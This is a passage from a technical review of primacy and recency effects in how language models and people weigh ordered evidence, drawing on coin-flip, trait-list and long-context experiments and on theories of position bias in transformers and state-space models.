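| gpt-oss-20b | −2.337 | −0.047 |

The 46 human players had a $\beta$ of 0.081, equivalent to a $\gamma$ of 0.92. Without extended reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Flash had a clear recency effect, equivalent to a $\gamma$ of 0.77. In a 15-round game, its first observation would have 3% of the weight of its last. Most of the other models leaned slightly towards primacy. With extended reasoning, every model in the table had a $\beta$ close to zero.

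These results count against the idea that language models always discount older evidence, but the players chose which buttons to press, so different models saw different evidence. Guiomar and colleagues also warn that $\beta$ is hard to estimate for players who choose almost at random, as gpt-oss-20b did without extended reasoning, so that model's extreme value may mean little. Most of the variation between models came from how decisively they acted on the evidence they had accumulated, and memory was not the main reason for bad final answers.

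Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, measured how much weight models give old evidence when new evidence arrives. They showed a model a record of up to 64 coin flips, then added new flips, usually 16, under the heading "New observations of this coin". They compared how much the old and new flips influenced the model's prediction, and from this calculated how many new flips the old record was worth. For an ideal reader, 64 old flips are worth 64 new ones.

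For Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the flips were worth 17. The value hardly grew once the record was longer than 32 flips, as expected with a constant discount. A $\gamma$ of about 0.96 reproduces the 17 and implies that no record of any length could be worth more than 19. This discount is much milder than the $\gamma$ of 0.47 that Gupta and colleagues fitted to the same model. The real change in Gupta and colleagues' data may not be the only reason for the difference, because the prompts were also worded differently. When Li and colleagues gave this model a list modelled on Gupta and colleagues' experiment, with a different rate of heads in each half, the last 50 flips again dominated its prediction.

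A constant discount doesn't describe all the models. For Qwen3.8-27B, old records of 8, 16, 32 and 64 flips carried as much weight as 2.5, 4.3, 8.6 and 21 new flips, roughly a third of their length each time, with no sign of levelling off. The layout of the text mattered even more, and changing it could turn a recency effect into a primacy effect with the same flips in the same order. When Li and colleagues put the 16 new flips on the same line as the old record instead of under a new heading, the new flips had no effect on Llama, and for Qwen3.8-27B the 64 old flips carried as much weight as 111 new ones.

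This suggests that inference about a speaker could depend on whether their remarks arrive in one message or several. For the same reason, it is risky to apply a $\gamma$ fitted on coin flips to conversation, where one observation might be a word, a sentence or a whole turn.

The experiment isn't a perfect test of an unchanging source. The new flips were 25% or 75% heads regardless of the old record, so some records of mostly heads ended with a run of mostly tails. A reader might reasonably have suspected that the source had changed, despite the heading. But that suspicion can't explain why the effect reversed when the heading was removed.

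Discounting nearly vanished when models wrote down the evidence. Three Qwen models that reasoned before answering listed the old and new counts and added them, and they treated 64 old flips as equal to 58 to 67 new ones. Among newer commercial models, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 also gave the old flips close to their full weight, although users can't turn off Opus 5.5's reasoning step. Without a reasoning step, the nine open models Li and colleagues tested treated a record of 64 flips as equal to 20 to 53 new ones when asked for an estimate. The largest, with 397 billion parameters, did no better than one with 8 billion.

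### The dispute over attention

Gupta and colleagues tested whether attention could explain any discounting of older evidence, and found almost no correlation between the amount of attention and the quality of the model's estimate. They gave Llama 3.1 8B a block of flips from one coin in the middle of flips from another and measured the total attention to each part. The correlation was 0.02 for one coin and −0.03 for the other.

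Zhang and colleagues report a correlation of −0.85 for the same model on the die task. The more attention the final layer gave to past rolls, the closer the model's prediction was to that of its best-fitting discounted learner. They call attention "a primary modulator" of the quality of inference, but their introduction describes that quality as "decoupled" from the size of the attention scores, which contradicts their result.

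The two correlations measure different things. Gupta and colleagues compared the model with an exact Bayesian learner across many lists with different mixtures of coins, while Zhang and colleagues compared it with a discounted learner across the steps of a growing sequence. Early in such a sequence, the model has few past rolls to attend to, and its predictions may also be at their worst. Attention and accuracy could then rise together even if neither affected the other. Comparing sequences of the same length would be a fairer test.

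Li and colleagues intervened on attention rather than measuring its correlation with other variables. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, they blocked all later text from attending to the earliest flips in a record of 64, but left the rest of the network's processing of those flips intact.

| Flips hidden | Value of the record in new flips |
|---|---|
| None | 14.4 |
| First 16 | 15.3 |
| First 32 | 10.6 |
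| First 48 | 4.2 |

The starting value is 14.4 rather than 17 because only a third of the records were used. Hiding most of the flips removed most of the record's value, so old evidence counts only if the model can attend to it. Hiding the first 16 made no clear difference, but with a $\gamma$ of 0.96, those flips would have had only about 8% of the record's total weight. These findings are compatible with Gupta and colleagues' result, because a model may need access to the evidence even if the evidence's influence isn't proportional to the attention it receives.

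### Long games against a fixed opponent

Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, found a decline in updating that discounting doesn't fully explain. Three open models repeatedly played a simple game against an opponent who was one of two types, each with its own fixed probabilities of playing A or B. After each round, the researchers used probes on the model's internal activity to estimate its odds on the two types. They compared the change in log-odds with the log-likelihood ratio of the opponent's latest action, which is the change an exact Bayesian would make.

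The two agreed fairly well at first, but by round 10 the correlation between them had fallen to less than half its initial value. In Llama 3.1 70B, the changes were about the right size in early rounds and too small later.

Discounting can produce some of this. A discounting player responds fully to each new action, but its old log-odds shrink at the same time, which partly cancels the response. If one opponent plays A 75% of the time and another plays it 25% of the time, then with $\gamma=0.8$ the correlation would settle at about 0.82, and the average change at three quarters of the correct size. For the correlation to fall by half, there must be another cause, which may be noise in the probes or models becoming less responsive to new evidence.

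An expectation that the opponent would change is not a good explanation either. The standard prompt for these games told the models that players might adapt their strategies, but a player who took this seriously should have responded more strongly to the latest actions, not less.

Sobotka and colleagues also tested how easily a probe could recover each of the opponent's past actions from Llama's internal activity in round 15. The first action and the most recent ones were the easiest to recover, and the middle ones were the hardest. Information that is easy to recover doesn't necessarily affect the model's conclusions. If it does here, no discount factor below 1 can describe the result, because discounting always gives the first action the least weight.

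## Primacy and the weight of first impressions

People sometimes give the most weight to the first thing they learn about someone. Psychologists have studied this since the 1940s, often by reading out lists of personality traits. Language models given similar lists don't respond in quite the same way.

### Asch's trait lists

In *Forming Impressions of Personality*, the psychologist Solomon Asch (1946) read 34 people six words describing a person: intelligent, industrious, impulsive, critical, stubborn and envious. Another 24 people heard the same words in reverse order. Most of the first group pictured an able person with some shortcomings, while most of the second pictured someone whose problems hindered their abilities. Words that could be praise or criticism, such as "impulsive" and "critical", tended to sound positive to the first group and negative to the second.

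Asch proposed that the first words set a direction and that listeners fit the later words to it where they can. On this account, an early position matters only because the early words affect how listeners understand the later ones. Sometimes a later word doesn't fit. When Asch put the dubious word "evasive" after six favourable or neutral words, some listeners pushed it into the background, but others felt it overturned their whole impression. The order effect was less clear in that experiment.

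Listeners also have to think they are hearing about one person. Asch told 52 people that the first three words of the original list described one person and the last three another, then revealed that all six described the same person. Thirty-two of them had difficulty forming a single impression, compared with 9 of 24 people who had heard the six words as one description from the start.

Words can colour each other without causing an order effect. A listener who interpreted "critical" in the light of all the other words would reach the same conclusion in either order. But suppose a listener settles the meaning of each word on hearing it and never goes back. Take two hypotheses with even odds, an able person and a troubled one. "Intelligent" favours the able person by 3 to 1 and "envious" favours the troubled one by 3 to 1. "Critical" is neutral, but this listener counts it as 2 to 1 evidence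 for whichever hypothesis is ahead. After "intelligent, critical, envious", the odds on the able person are

$$3\times 2\times\frac{1}{3}=2$$

and after the reverse order they are 1/2. A coherent listener would end at even odds both times. This listener has a primacy effect despite remembering every word.

The order of a description could also be a legitimate clue, if people mention the most important things first. Sullivan's *The Primacy Effect in Impression Formation* (2019) tested this explanation of the primacy effect using descriptions like "fun, witty, and vicious" and the same words reversed. It found a small primacy effect but no evidence for the explanation, as quoted in FORRT's *Forming impressions of personality*, a record of attempts to replicate Asch. The two other replications FORRT lists concern Asch's work on the traits "warm" and "cold", not word order.

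Studies of other kinds of impression have mixed results. *Matters Order* (2019) reports strong primacy in three experiments on implicit attitudes to other people, with nearly 900 participants. But *There is no primacy effect in interpersonal perception* (2020), which studied judgements of people's actual behaviour, found that overall impressions were more closely related to how people behaved in later situations than in earlier ones. A chatbot's evidence about a user is usually closer to behaviour than to a list of adjectives, so Asch's result may not be the best guide to what a human reader would do in its place.

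### One judgement or several

Later psychologists replaced Asch's written sketches with numerical ratings. Norman Anderson and Alfred Barrios published an early study of this kind, *Primacy Effects in Personality Impression Formation*, in 1961. Hendrick and Costantini (1970) describe the typical experiment in *Number averaging behavior*. The experimenter reads out sets of six or eight adjectives, and after each set the listener rates the person described. Ratings are usually higher when the good traits come first.

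This primacy effect depends on asking for a single rating at the end. Hendrick and Costantini report that it turned into a recency effect when listeners had to rate the person after every word, recall the words or say each one aloud. In *Sequential effects in impression formation with binary intermittent responding* (1969), 100 students also showed recency when they heard three good and three bad traits, in all 20 possible arrangements, and indicated after each word whether they liked the person. One plausible reason is that attention usually flags towards the end of a list, and having to respond to each word prevents this.

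Hendrick and Costantini found the same primacy effect with numbers, which don't change meaning in context as "critical" does. They read sets of three high and three low numbers, all with a true average of 95.8, to 17 students and asked for an impression of the average. The students' mean answer was 101.7 when the high numbers came first and 85.1 when the low numbers came first. This gap implies that the students gave the first three numbers about 56% of the weight. Primacy can evidently occur without the shifts in meaning that Asch proposed, though these may contribute to it in trait lists.

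### The belief-adjustment model

Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn proposed a model in 1992 to explain when people show primacy and when they show recency. Its central rule, as given in *A Pragmatic Account of the Weak Evidence Effect*, is that people start from their current belief and adjust it for each new piece of evidence:

$$S_k=S_{k-1}+w_k\,[\,s(x_k)-R\,]$$

Here $S_k$ is the strength of belief after $k$ pieces of evidence, from 0 to 1. The strength of the new evidence, $s(x_k)$, runs from −1 to 1, and $R$ is the reference point people compare it with. When people judge whether evidence counts for or against a claim, $R$ is zero. In the simplest version, the weight $w_k$ is $1-S_{k-1}$ for supporting evidence and $S_{k-1}$ for contrary evidence. This predicts that the same contrary evidence lowers a strong belief more than a weak one, as Adelman, Bresnick and colleagues describe in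 *Information Order Effects on Expert Judgment*.

This contrast produces a recency effect. Suppose someone starts with a belief of 0.5 and receives one supporting and one contrary piece of evidence, each with a strength of 0.5. If the supporting piece comes first, belief rises to 0.75 and then falls to 0.375. If the contrary piece comes first, belief falls to 0.25 and then rises to 0.625. A Bayesian who considered the two pieces equally strong would end at 0.5 in either order.

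From this starting point, the final beliefs in the two orders differ by the square of the evidence's strength, so strongly conflicting evidence should cause the largest recency effects. Two supporting pieces should cause none; with strengths of 0.5 and 0.2, for example, belief ends at 0.8 in either order. *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) found recency with conflicting evidence, and more of it when the pieces were further apart in value. Training people to understand the task did not eliminate the recency effect.

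The model also allows for primacy. When people give only one judgement at the end of a short, simple series, they are supposed to take the first item as their starting point and make a single adjustment for everything else, which tends to be too small. If the evidence is too complicated to combine in one go, they fall back on adjusting item by item. In a long series, they gradually stop responding to new evidence. For mixed evidence, the predictions are:

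| Series | Judgement after each item | One judgement at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Short and simple | Recency | Primacy |
| Short and complex | Recency | Recency |
| Long | Shift towards primacy | Shift towards primacy |

The first row matches the results with trait words. Recency also appears when people estimate probabilities step by step. In *The effects of base rate neglect on sequential belief updating*, participants saw eight coloured beads drawn from a hidden box and updated their estimate of which box it was. Their final estimate for a box was higher when the beads favouring it came late than when the same beads came early.

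When people estimate a quantity rather than weigh evidence for a claim, the model sets $R$ to their current estimate. The rule then becomes a running average, $S_k=S_{k-1}+w_k\,[s(x_k)-S_{k-1}]$. If the weight shrinks as $1/k$, every observation counts equally and order has no effect. If the weight stays constant, older observations count less, so people can show recency just because they don't reduce the weight as observations accumulate.

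A chatbot that replies after every message is somewhat like a person who judges after each item, and a model that reads a whole file before answering is more like someone who judges once at the end. But the belief-adjustment model describes limits of human attention and effort, so it gives little reason to expect the same results from a language model.

### Three effects called primacy

Researchers use "primacy effect" to mean three different things: preferring the first option in a list, recalling the first item best, and giving the first evidence the most weight. Each requires a different test, and only the third is directly relevant to how a model infers who is speaking.

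People can prefer the first option they see without any evidence that it is better. In *First Is Best*, people saw pairs of names such as Jim and Jon, and in an automatic test they associated whichever name came first more strongly with "better". They expressed no such preference when asked directly. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2023), in *Primacy Effect of ChatGPT*, found a similar bias in gpt-3.5-turbo, an early chat model, when it chose a label for a text from a list. It chose labels near the top too often, and in one dataset, shuffling the list of 42 labels changed its answer for 87.9% of the texts.

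This bias could distort an experiment on speaker inference. If the question is "Is the writer a nurse or a patient?", a model that favours the first option will answer "nurse" too often, regardless of what the writer said or in what order. Asking the question with the options in both orders and averaging the log-odds would remove the bias if it is constant.

The recall effect concerns what people remember. *Emotional Context Shapes the Serial Position Curve* found the usual pattern, in which people recalled the first five and last five words of a list better than those in the middle. Wang and colleagues credit this effect to Asch, but Asch explicitly distinguished primacy in trait lists from the primacy Hermann Ebbinghaus had found in memory.

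People can remember early evidence well without giving it the most weight in a judgement. Bond, Carlson and colleagues (2006), drawing on earlier work by Hastie and Park, distinguish judgements that people form as evidence arrives, which tend to show primacy, from those they construct later from memory, which tend to show recency. A language model might similarly quote a user's first message perfectly but give it too little or too much weight when inferring who the user is.

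To test for primacy in a model's inference about a speaker, the experimenter has to keep the question the same, change the order of the evidence, and measure whether a remark shifts the model's log-odds more when it comes first.

### Trait lists in language models

Hämäläinen (2025), in *On Psychology of AI*, adapted Asch's experiment for three commercial models. The study used 200 pairs of job candidates who shared the same three good and three bad traits, drawn at random for each pair from a list of opposites Asch used. One candidate's description began with the good traits and the other's with the bad ones.

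In the first experiment, each model saw both candidates and had to choose one to interview. In the second, it saw one candidate at a time and rated each from 1 to 5. Hämäläinen ran both experiments on the same day in January 2025, so all three models are now old.

| Model | Chose good traits first | Chose bad traits first | Rated good traits first higher | Rated bad traits first higher | Gave equal ratings |
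|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 65.5% | 31% | 9.5% | 23% | 67.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 47.5% | 47.5% | 1.5% | 59% | 39.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 0% | 5% | 17.5% | 77.5% |

When choosing between two candidates, GPT-4o showed primacy, Gemini was evenly split, and Claude always refused, pointing out that the two had the same characteristics. When rating candidates separately, GPT-4o and Claude mostly gave equal scores, unlike Gemini. When the scores differed, all three models leaned towards recency, usually giving the higher score to the candidate whose good traits came last. A five-point scale is too coarse to show small differences, so the equal scores don't prove that order had no effect.

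The separate ratings are the better comparison with Asch, who read each list to a different group. They also avoid two problems with the forced choice. First, the two lists differ only in order, so the model has no other basis for choosing between them, and GPT-4o may have taken the good traits at the top as a sign of what the describer wanted to emphasise. Second, Gemini's even split is ambiguous. Hämäläinen randomised which candidate came first, so a model that always picked the first candidate, regardless of traits, would also split roughly evenly.

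People who give one rating after a short list of traits usually show primacy, the opposite of what these models did. The study tested only one wording for each experiment, though, and Hämäläinen acknowledges that a different prompt might change the results.

### Separating position from wording and source

In *Words Speak Louder Than Order*, Fitch (2026) measured the effect of changes in wording. Fitch gave Gemma 4-e4b, a small Google model, two short documents that recommended different words, such as "Agile" and "Waterfall", two methods of managing projects, and asked it which to use. One document was an official guideline and the other a recent team update, except in conditions with neutral headings such as "Document A". The study used 13 word pairs and ten phrasings of the documents.

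A model might choose "Waterfall" because it likes the word, because it trusts the document, or because of where the document stands. Fitch separated these causes by running every pair in four versions. For one of the phrasings, the reported effects imply the following average log-odds for the second word in each pair, using natural logarithms:

| First document | Second document | Log-odds of "Waterfall" |
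|---|---|---|
| Guideline: Agile | Update: Waterfall | +0.80 |
| Update: Waterfall | Guideline: Agile | +1.31 |
| Guideline: Waterfall | Update: Agile | −0.78 |
| Update: Agile | Guideline: Waterfall | −1.33 |

Each word appears equally often in each document and each position, so the average of all four rows gives the preference for the word itself, which is almost exactly zero here. The first two rows, where the update recommends "Waterfall", average about +1.05, and the last two, where it recommends "Agile", average about −1.05, which shows the effect of the source. The two middle rows, where "Waterfall" comes first, average +0.265, and the outer two, where it comes second, average −0.265, which shows that the effect of position is a primacy effect.

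Swapping only the documents, as in the first two rows, would not distinguish a bias toward the update from a bias toward the word "Waterfall". In a pilot without the full design, word biases created a spurious effect of 1.58 in log-odds.

Fitch reports half-effects, which are distances from the midpoint between the two positions. Moving a recommendation from second place to first therefore has a full effect of 2 × 0.265 = 0.53, which multiplies its odds of being chosen by $e^{0.53}\approx 1.7$. In an otherwise even choice, the first recommendation would be chosen 57% of the time. The half-effect of the source was 1.054, about four times as large, so attributing a recommendation to the update rather than the guideline multiplied its odds by about 8.

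All ten phrasings produced primacy on average, but the half-effect varied from 0.17 to 0.88, which means that being first multiplied a recommendation's odds by between 1.4 and 5.9. Primacy was strongest with neutral headings and documents that were identical except for the recommended word. Varying the sentences reduced the half-effect by 0.25, but this comparison is uncertain because Fitch averaged the results for varied sentences over two arrangements and those for identical sentences over only one.

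One explanation Fitch tested for primacy was that the model copies a repeated phrase, such as "is Agile", from the first document. If so, removing the phrase should weaken primacy. Removing it strengthened primacy by 0.40 with neutral headings and had no detectable effect with labelled sources. The four-to-one ratio between source and position comes from a wording without the repeated phrase. With the phrase included, the ratio was about 2.5 to 1.

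The source can reasonably matter, since a recent update may well replace an older guideline. The primacy effect is harder to justify, because the labels already indicate which document is newer, and a reader who took the printed order as a sign of age would presumably favour the later document. However, these results cover only one small model and pairs of project-management terms. In the coin-flip experiments of Gupta and colleagues, two versions of the older Gemma 2 showed some of the strongest recency effects, so Gemma models do not always favour early evidence.

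### Moving one piece of evidence

Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, tested the effect of position when sources did not conflict. They gave models a list of ten experimental results and asked for the probability that a biological hypothesis was true, such as that a drug increases the activity of a gene. One result strongly supported the hypothesis, and the other nine were neutral filler. They placed the supporting result in position 1, 4, 7 or 10 and always kept the filler in the same order. The test covered 768 hypotheses across three areas of biology.

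The table shows the models' log-odds when the supporting result came first, minus the average for the three later positions. Values are in decibans (ten times the base-10 logarithm of the odds), and a positive value means primacy. Ibis0 is a family of models that Igoe and colleagues trained from an open model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, to give accurate probabilities for questions of this kind.

| Model | Difference (decibans) | Odds multiplied by |
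|---|---|---|
| Ibis0, classifier | +1.01 | 1.26 |
| Qwen3, no written reasoning | +0.69 | 1.17 |
| Qwen3, written reasoning | +0.20 | 1.05 |
| Ibis0, no written reasoning | +0.18 | 1.04 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | −0.03 | 0.99 |
| Claude Opus 5 | −0.27 | 0.94 |
| Ibis0, written reasoning | −0.27 | 0.94 |

Only the figure for GPT-5.6 Sol is indistinguishable from zero. The four models with positive figures are further exceptions to the idea that language models always discount older evidence.

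Written reasoning reduced the figure by about half a deciban in both the original Qwen3 and the trained version, though the estimate for the original is imprecise and its 95% interval only just excludes zero. Training without written reasoning also reduced it by about half a deciban, from 0.69 to 0.18. Training and written reasoning together produced a small recency effect. Each therefore seems to have shifted weight towards later evidence rather than corrected whatever bias the model had. In the button game of Guiomar and colleagues, by contrast, extended reasoning brought the bias close to zero both in models with a primacy bias and in models with a recency bias.

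The form of the answer also mattered. The Ibis0 classifier, which outputs a number directly instead of writing a probability in words, had the largest primacy effect. Its probabilities were also the most accurate overall, measured by their average squared distance from the outcomes, so ranking the models by accuracy would not have identified the one with the largest order effect.

These effects are small compared with some of the models' other inconsistencies. Igoe and colleagues also gave the models a supporting result and an equally strong contrary one, first separately and then together, and averaged over both orders. For independent evidence, the separate changes in log-odds should add up to the combined change. For Qwen3 without written reasoning, the combined change differed from this sum by 7.54 decibans on average, a factor of 5.7 in the odds. The difference was 1.55 decibans for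 Claude Opus 5 and 0.26 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Because the position test has only one informative result, it can't detect the process Asch described, in which early evidence changes the interpretation of later, ambiguous evidence. Neutral filler contains nothing to reinterpret, whereas a user's later remarks are often ambiguous.

Comparing the first position with the average of the others can also miss part of the pattern. In Ibis0 without written reasoning, the supporting result had as much influence in the last position as in the first, and less in between. Sobotka and colleagues' probes on Llama 3.1 70B showed a similar dip in the middle.

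## Why transformers favour some positions

In some of the judgement experiments, evidence at the start or end of a prompt had more influence than evidence in the middle. Researchers first observed this pattern with long documents. They have since traced parts of it to the design of transformers and parts to training, and neither cause depends on what the text is about.

### Lost in the middle

In 2023, Nelson Liu and colleagues gave language models a question and a set of documents, one of which contained the answer, and varied that document's position. Accuracy was highest when the document was near the beginning or the end and much lower in between, so a graph of accuracy against position is U-shaped. The effect became known as "lost in the middle". Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, notes that GPT-3.5 and Claude both showed it severely.

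Some newer models still have this weakness. *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training* (2026) describes tests in which Hunyuan-A13B, an open model from Tencent, had to retrieve a fact from a long text. In texts of 16,000 to 64,000 tokens, the model gave the right answer an especially low probability when the fact was 30% to 80% of the way through. Further training on long texts substantially reduced the problem.

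Other training can make position almost irrelevant. *LongCrafter* (2026) placed a key document at five different positions among 20. After training on *LongCrafter*'s data, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B almost always found it at every position. With other training data, the same models did steadily worse the later the document came, and one version of Qwen fell to about 40%. Recent models can therefore be sensitive to position without showing the familiar U-shaped curve.

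There is less evidence about the largest models. Rizwan, Abdus Salam and Uddin (2026), in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, point out that the technical report on Kimi K3, a model that accepts a million tokens, gives benchmark scores but not measurements of how the model's attention varies with position.

### How early tokens gain influence

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, attribute primacy to the causal mask. They analysed a simplified transformer with only attention layers.

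In the first layer, each token's vector becomes a mixture of itself and the vectors of the tokens before it. The second layer mixes these mixtures, all of which contain something from the first token. The first token's vector never mixes with any other, because the mask blocks attention to later tokens. With each layer, the first token therefore makes up a larger share of every later token's vector.

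Take three tokens, each of which attends equally to everything it can see. After one layer, the third token's vector is one third token 1, one third token 2 and one third itself. In the second layer it averages three vectors, of which the first is entirely token 1, the second is half token 1 and the third is one third token 1. Token 1's share of the result is

$$\frac{1}{3}\left(1+\frac{1}{2}+\frac{1}{3}\right)=\frac{11}{18}$$

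Token 2 has 5/18 and token 3 only 2/18. By the tenth layer, token 1 would have 99.8%.

Attention in a real model is far from equal, but softmax, the function that converts scores into attention weights, never gives a visible token a weight of exactly zero. Wu and colleagues prove that as long as the weights stay above some minimum, token 1's share still approaches 100% as the number of layers grows, whatever the text. Letting each token attend only to a short window of recent tokens slows this but doesn't stop it.

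Positional encoding can instead favour nearby tokens. One type subtracts a fixed penalty from the attention score for each step of distance, so the weight falls by a constant factor with each step back. The table shows how the third token's vector in the example changes if that factor is one half.

| Attention | Layers | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
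| Equal | 2 | 61% | 28% | 11% |
| Halves with each step back | 1 | 14% | 29% | 57% |
| Halves with each step back | 2 | 32% | 35% | 33% |

After one layer, the decay strongly favours the latest token. A second layer almost cancels this bias, because early tokens also contribute through the tokens in between. Wu and colleagues show that the most influential position moves towards the start as a network gets deeper, and towards the end as the decay gets stronger. In the last row of the table, the middle token has the most influence. Rotary encoding, which rotates parts of the vectors, can also favour nearby tokens, but much more weakly.

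Wu and colleagues also trained small networks to find which of eight items matched a query. Even when the training data put the answer at every position equally often, adding layers biased the networks more towards earlier items under every encoding they tried. A U-shaped curve appeared only when the training data always put the answer first or last, and only in networks with positional encoding. The mask can therefore explain the primacy effect but not the full U-shaped curve.

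### Why influence doesn't collapse onto the first token

Wu and colleagues' theorem implies that the first token should have almost all the influence on the predictions of many language models, because they have dozens of layers. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026) object in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* that this doesn't happen in real models, and that the theorem leaves out residual connections. These connections add the result of attention to a token's existing vector instead of replacing it, so part of every token passes through each layer unchanged.

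Suppose that in the three-token example, half of each vector carries over and the other half comes from equal attention. After two layers, the shares are about 32%, 24% and 44%, which form a shallow U. But this mixing only delays the collapse, and after 36 layers token 1 would again have more than 99.9%. Herasimchyk and colleagues prove that this eventually happens with any fixed share for attention. In an infinitely deep network, later tokens keep some influence only if attention's share shrinks with depth fast enough for the sum over all layers to be finite.

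Real networks have a limited number of layers, so the size of attention's share in each layer matters. Herasimchyk and colleagues measured these shares in ten open models with 3 billion to 176 billion parameters, and used them to predict how much each position influences the next token. They compared these predictions with the measured influence, which they calculated as how sensitive the model's top prediction was to small changes in each token's vector. The measured influence was often U-shaped. The table shows the average error of the predictions, where 0.5 would mean the predicted influence was off by half the length of the text.

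| Assumption about attention's share | Average error |
|---|---|
| Attention only | 0.62 |
| Half in every layer | 0.60 |
| Measured separately in each layer | 0.09 |

This success depended little on the content of the text. For the five models whose encoding penalises distance, Herasimchyk and colleagues set the content-dependent part of the attention scores to zero, and the errors were still only 0.02 to 0.15 on their main set of texts. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) likewise found that the importance of each position stayed stable across texts, even when the words were scrambled. Herasimchyk and colleagues also made attention stronger or weaker in six models, and their theory correctly predicted the direction of change in primacy or recency in all 24 comparisons.

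Chowdhury argues that the U-shaped curve exists before training. In a 24-layer Qwen2 network with random weights, influence was high at both ends of the text and low in the middle, with or without rotary encoding. Training increased the ratio between the curve's highest and lowest points from about 100 to about 1,000.

In Chowdhury's theory of the untrained network, the recency effect is a spike at the last token. In the trained network, it covers the final 10 to 15% of the text. The last token before the reply in a chat is a formatting marker, so a spike there would not favour the user's latest remark. A recency effect on whole remarks requires the broader effect that training produced.

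Influence also differs from accuracy, and Herasimchyk and colleagues leave the connection between the two to future work. Qwen2.5 7B, one of their ten models, is also one of the two that found documents almost perfectly at every position after training on *LongCrafter*'s data. A position with little influence on a typical prediction may still be easy for the model to use when a question requires it.

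### The demands of training

In *Lost in the Middle*, Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025) propose instead that models favour certain positions because their training tasks reward it. They trained GPT-2 and Llama networks from scratch on tasks from human memory research, using lists of 64 random nouns.

| Training task | Result |
|---|---|
| Repeat the whole list in any order | Almost perfect recall, usually starting from the beginning |
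| Repeat the last one to seven words | Better recall towards the end |
| Both | U-shaped accuracy in GPT-2; almost perfect recall in Llama, starting from either end |

The second task rewards memory for the last few words, which explains the recency effect. The primacy effect is more surprising, since the first task rewards every position equally. It appeared mainly in which word the networks produced first, rather than in how many they got right. Salvatore and colleagues attribute it to processing the list from left to right, so their account still depends on something like Wu and colleagues' mask. In both sets of experiments, the U-shaped pattern depended on what the training data rewarded.

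Another possible source of primacy is the attention sink. Attention weights have to sum to one, so when a part of the network has nothing useful to attend to, its weight must still go somewhere. Much of it goes to the first token, which is often a marker for the start of the text. Rizwan and colleagues cite a 15-billion-parameter model that gave the first token 46.7% of its attention on average.

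Salvatore and colleagues disrupted attention in the layers with the strongest sinks. Performance got worse on the task of recalling the whole list, especially for the first word, but hardly changed on the task of recalling the last few words. The GPT-2 networks trained on both tasks also lost their U-shaped curve. This links attention sinks to primacy, although disrupting entire layers could have had other effects.

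The sinks seem to depend on how the model is trained. Rizwan and colleagues trained the same small transformer either to predict every token or to predict only the answer at the end. The first token received 31.6% of the attention with every-token training and 4.9% with answer-only training, with almost the same accuracy. The 31.6% is an average of three runs that ranged from 9% to 46%, but the three answer-only runs were all close to 5%. Ordinary language models also learn by predicting every token, so their training creates the same kind of pressure towards large sinks.

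A large sink doesn't necessarily mean that early evidence gets more weight, because the first token usually has little content. Newer designs can nearly eliminate sinks by letting the network discard the output of attention. In the 15-billion-parameter model, this reduced the first token's share of attention from 46.7% to 4.8%. Rizwan and colleagues argue that removing the sink and getting a model to use a long text more evenly are separate problems, though their own measurements of position bias were too noisy to settle this.

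### Models without attention

Primacy can also appear in networks without attention or a causal mask. Salvatore and colleagues gave the whole-list task to a recurrent network, which processes one item at a time and keeps a running summary, and found a strong primacy effect. T5, a transformer in which each input token can attend to those before and after it, showed none. These results fit the idea that one-way processing causes primacy, but T5 differs from GPT-2 in other ways too.

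*Emergence of the Primacy Effect in Structured State-Space Models* (Morita, 2025) tested recognition instead of recall. Networks received up to 256 random numbers, then had to classify each number in a second series by whether it had appeared in the first. S4, a state-space model that compresses all input so far into a fixed-size summary, was most accurate for the earliest numbers. An LSTM, the standard type of recurrent network, was equally accurate for all positions. Since Salvatore and colleagues' recurrent network did show primacy, one-way processing is apparently not enough to produce it in every network and task.

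A transformer solved Morita's task perfectly, so there was no bias to measure. Morita argues that primacy in transformers must come from the data or the task, because input order doesn't affect a transformer without positional encoding. But this premise holds only if the transformer also has no causal mask. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, networks with a causal mask and no positional encoding clearly favoured the first position compared with networks that had neither.

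Large language models without attention can also show a U-shaped accuracy curve. In *Emergence of Primacy and Recency Effect in Mamba*, Airlangga, AlQuabeh and colleagues (2025) tested two models built on Mamba, a state-space design. They gave each model a list of 8 to 128 facts, such as "Mike likes Sara", and asked about one of them. Accuracy was highest for facts near the start and end of the list.

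The primacy effect depended on a small set of channels in the model's memory that retain early information. When the researchers blocked these channels at the first fact, accuracy on that fact dropped sharply, whereas blocking the same number of random channels made little difference. They attribute recency to exponential decay, which shrinks the contribution of older inputs at each step. Inserting random words before the question lowered accuracy at every position, but especially for the latest facts.

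The transformer design is therefore one route to these biases, but other designs produce similar ones.

### Changing the position numbers

Chlon and colleagues, who measured how much order sensitivity worsens prediction, also tested how much of that sensitivity comes from positional encoding. Token position numbers normally run from the beginning of a prompt to the end. In Qwen2.5 7B, the researchers restarted the numbering at each example, without changing the model's weights or the text, and compared the model's predictions across 16 orders of the same examples.

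On a prediction task where order carried no information, restarting the position numbers for each example reduced the variance between orders about 21-fold, from 0.0051 to 0.00024, and the standard deviation about 4.6-fold. Predictions became slightly worse, with average log loss rising from 0.616 to 0.636. Giving each example a random starting number did not reduce the variance, so the benefit came from giving all the examples the same numbers.

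In a second task, the model needed the position numbers that had caused unwanted order effects in the earlier task, because the first example had a special meaning and the model had to identify it. Restarting the numbers raised the loss from 0.12 to 0.66. If the loss is in natural-log units, the probability of the right answer typically fell from about 88% to 52%.

Restarting the position numbers leaves the causal mask in place, so the mask may cause some of the remaining variance. But on this task, most of the order effect evidently depended on the position numbers.

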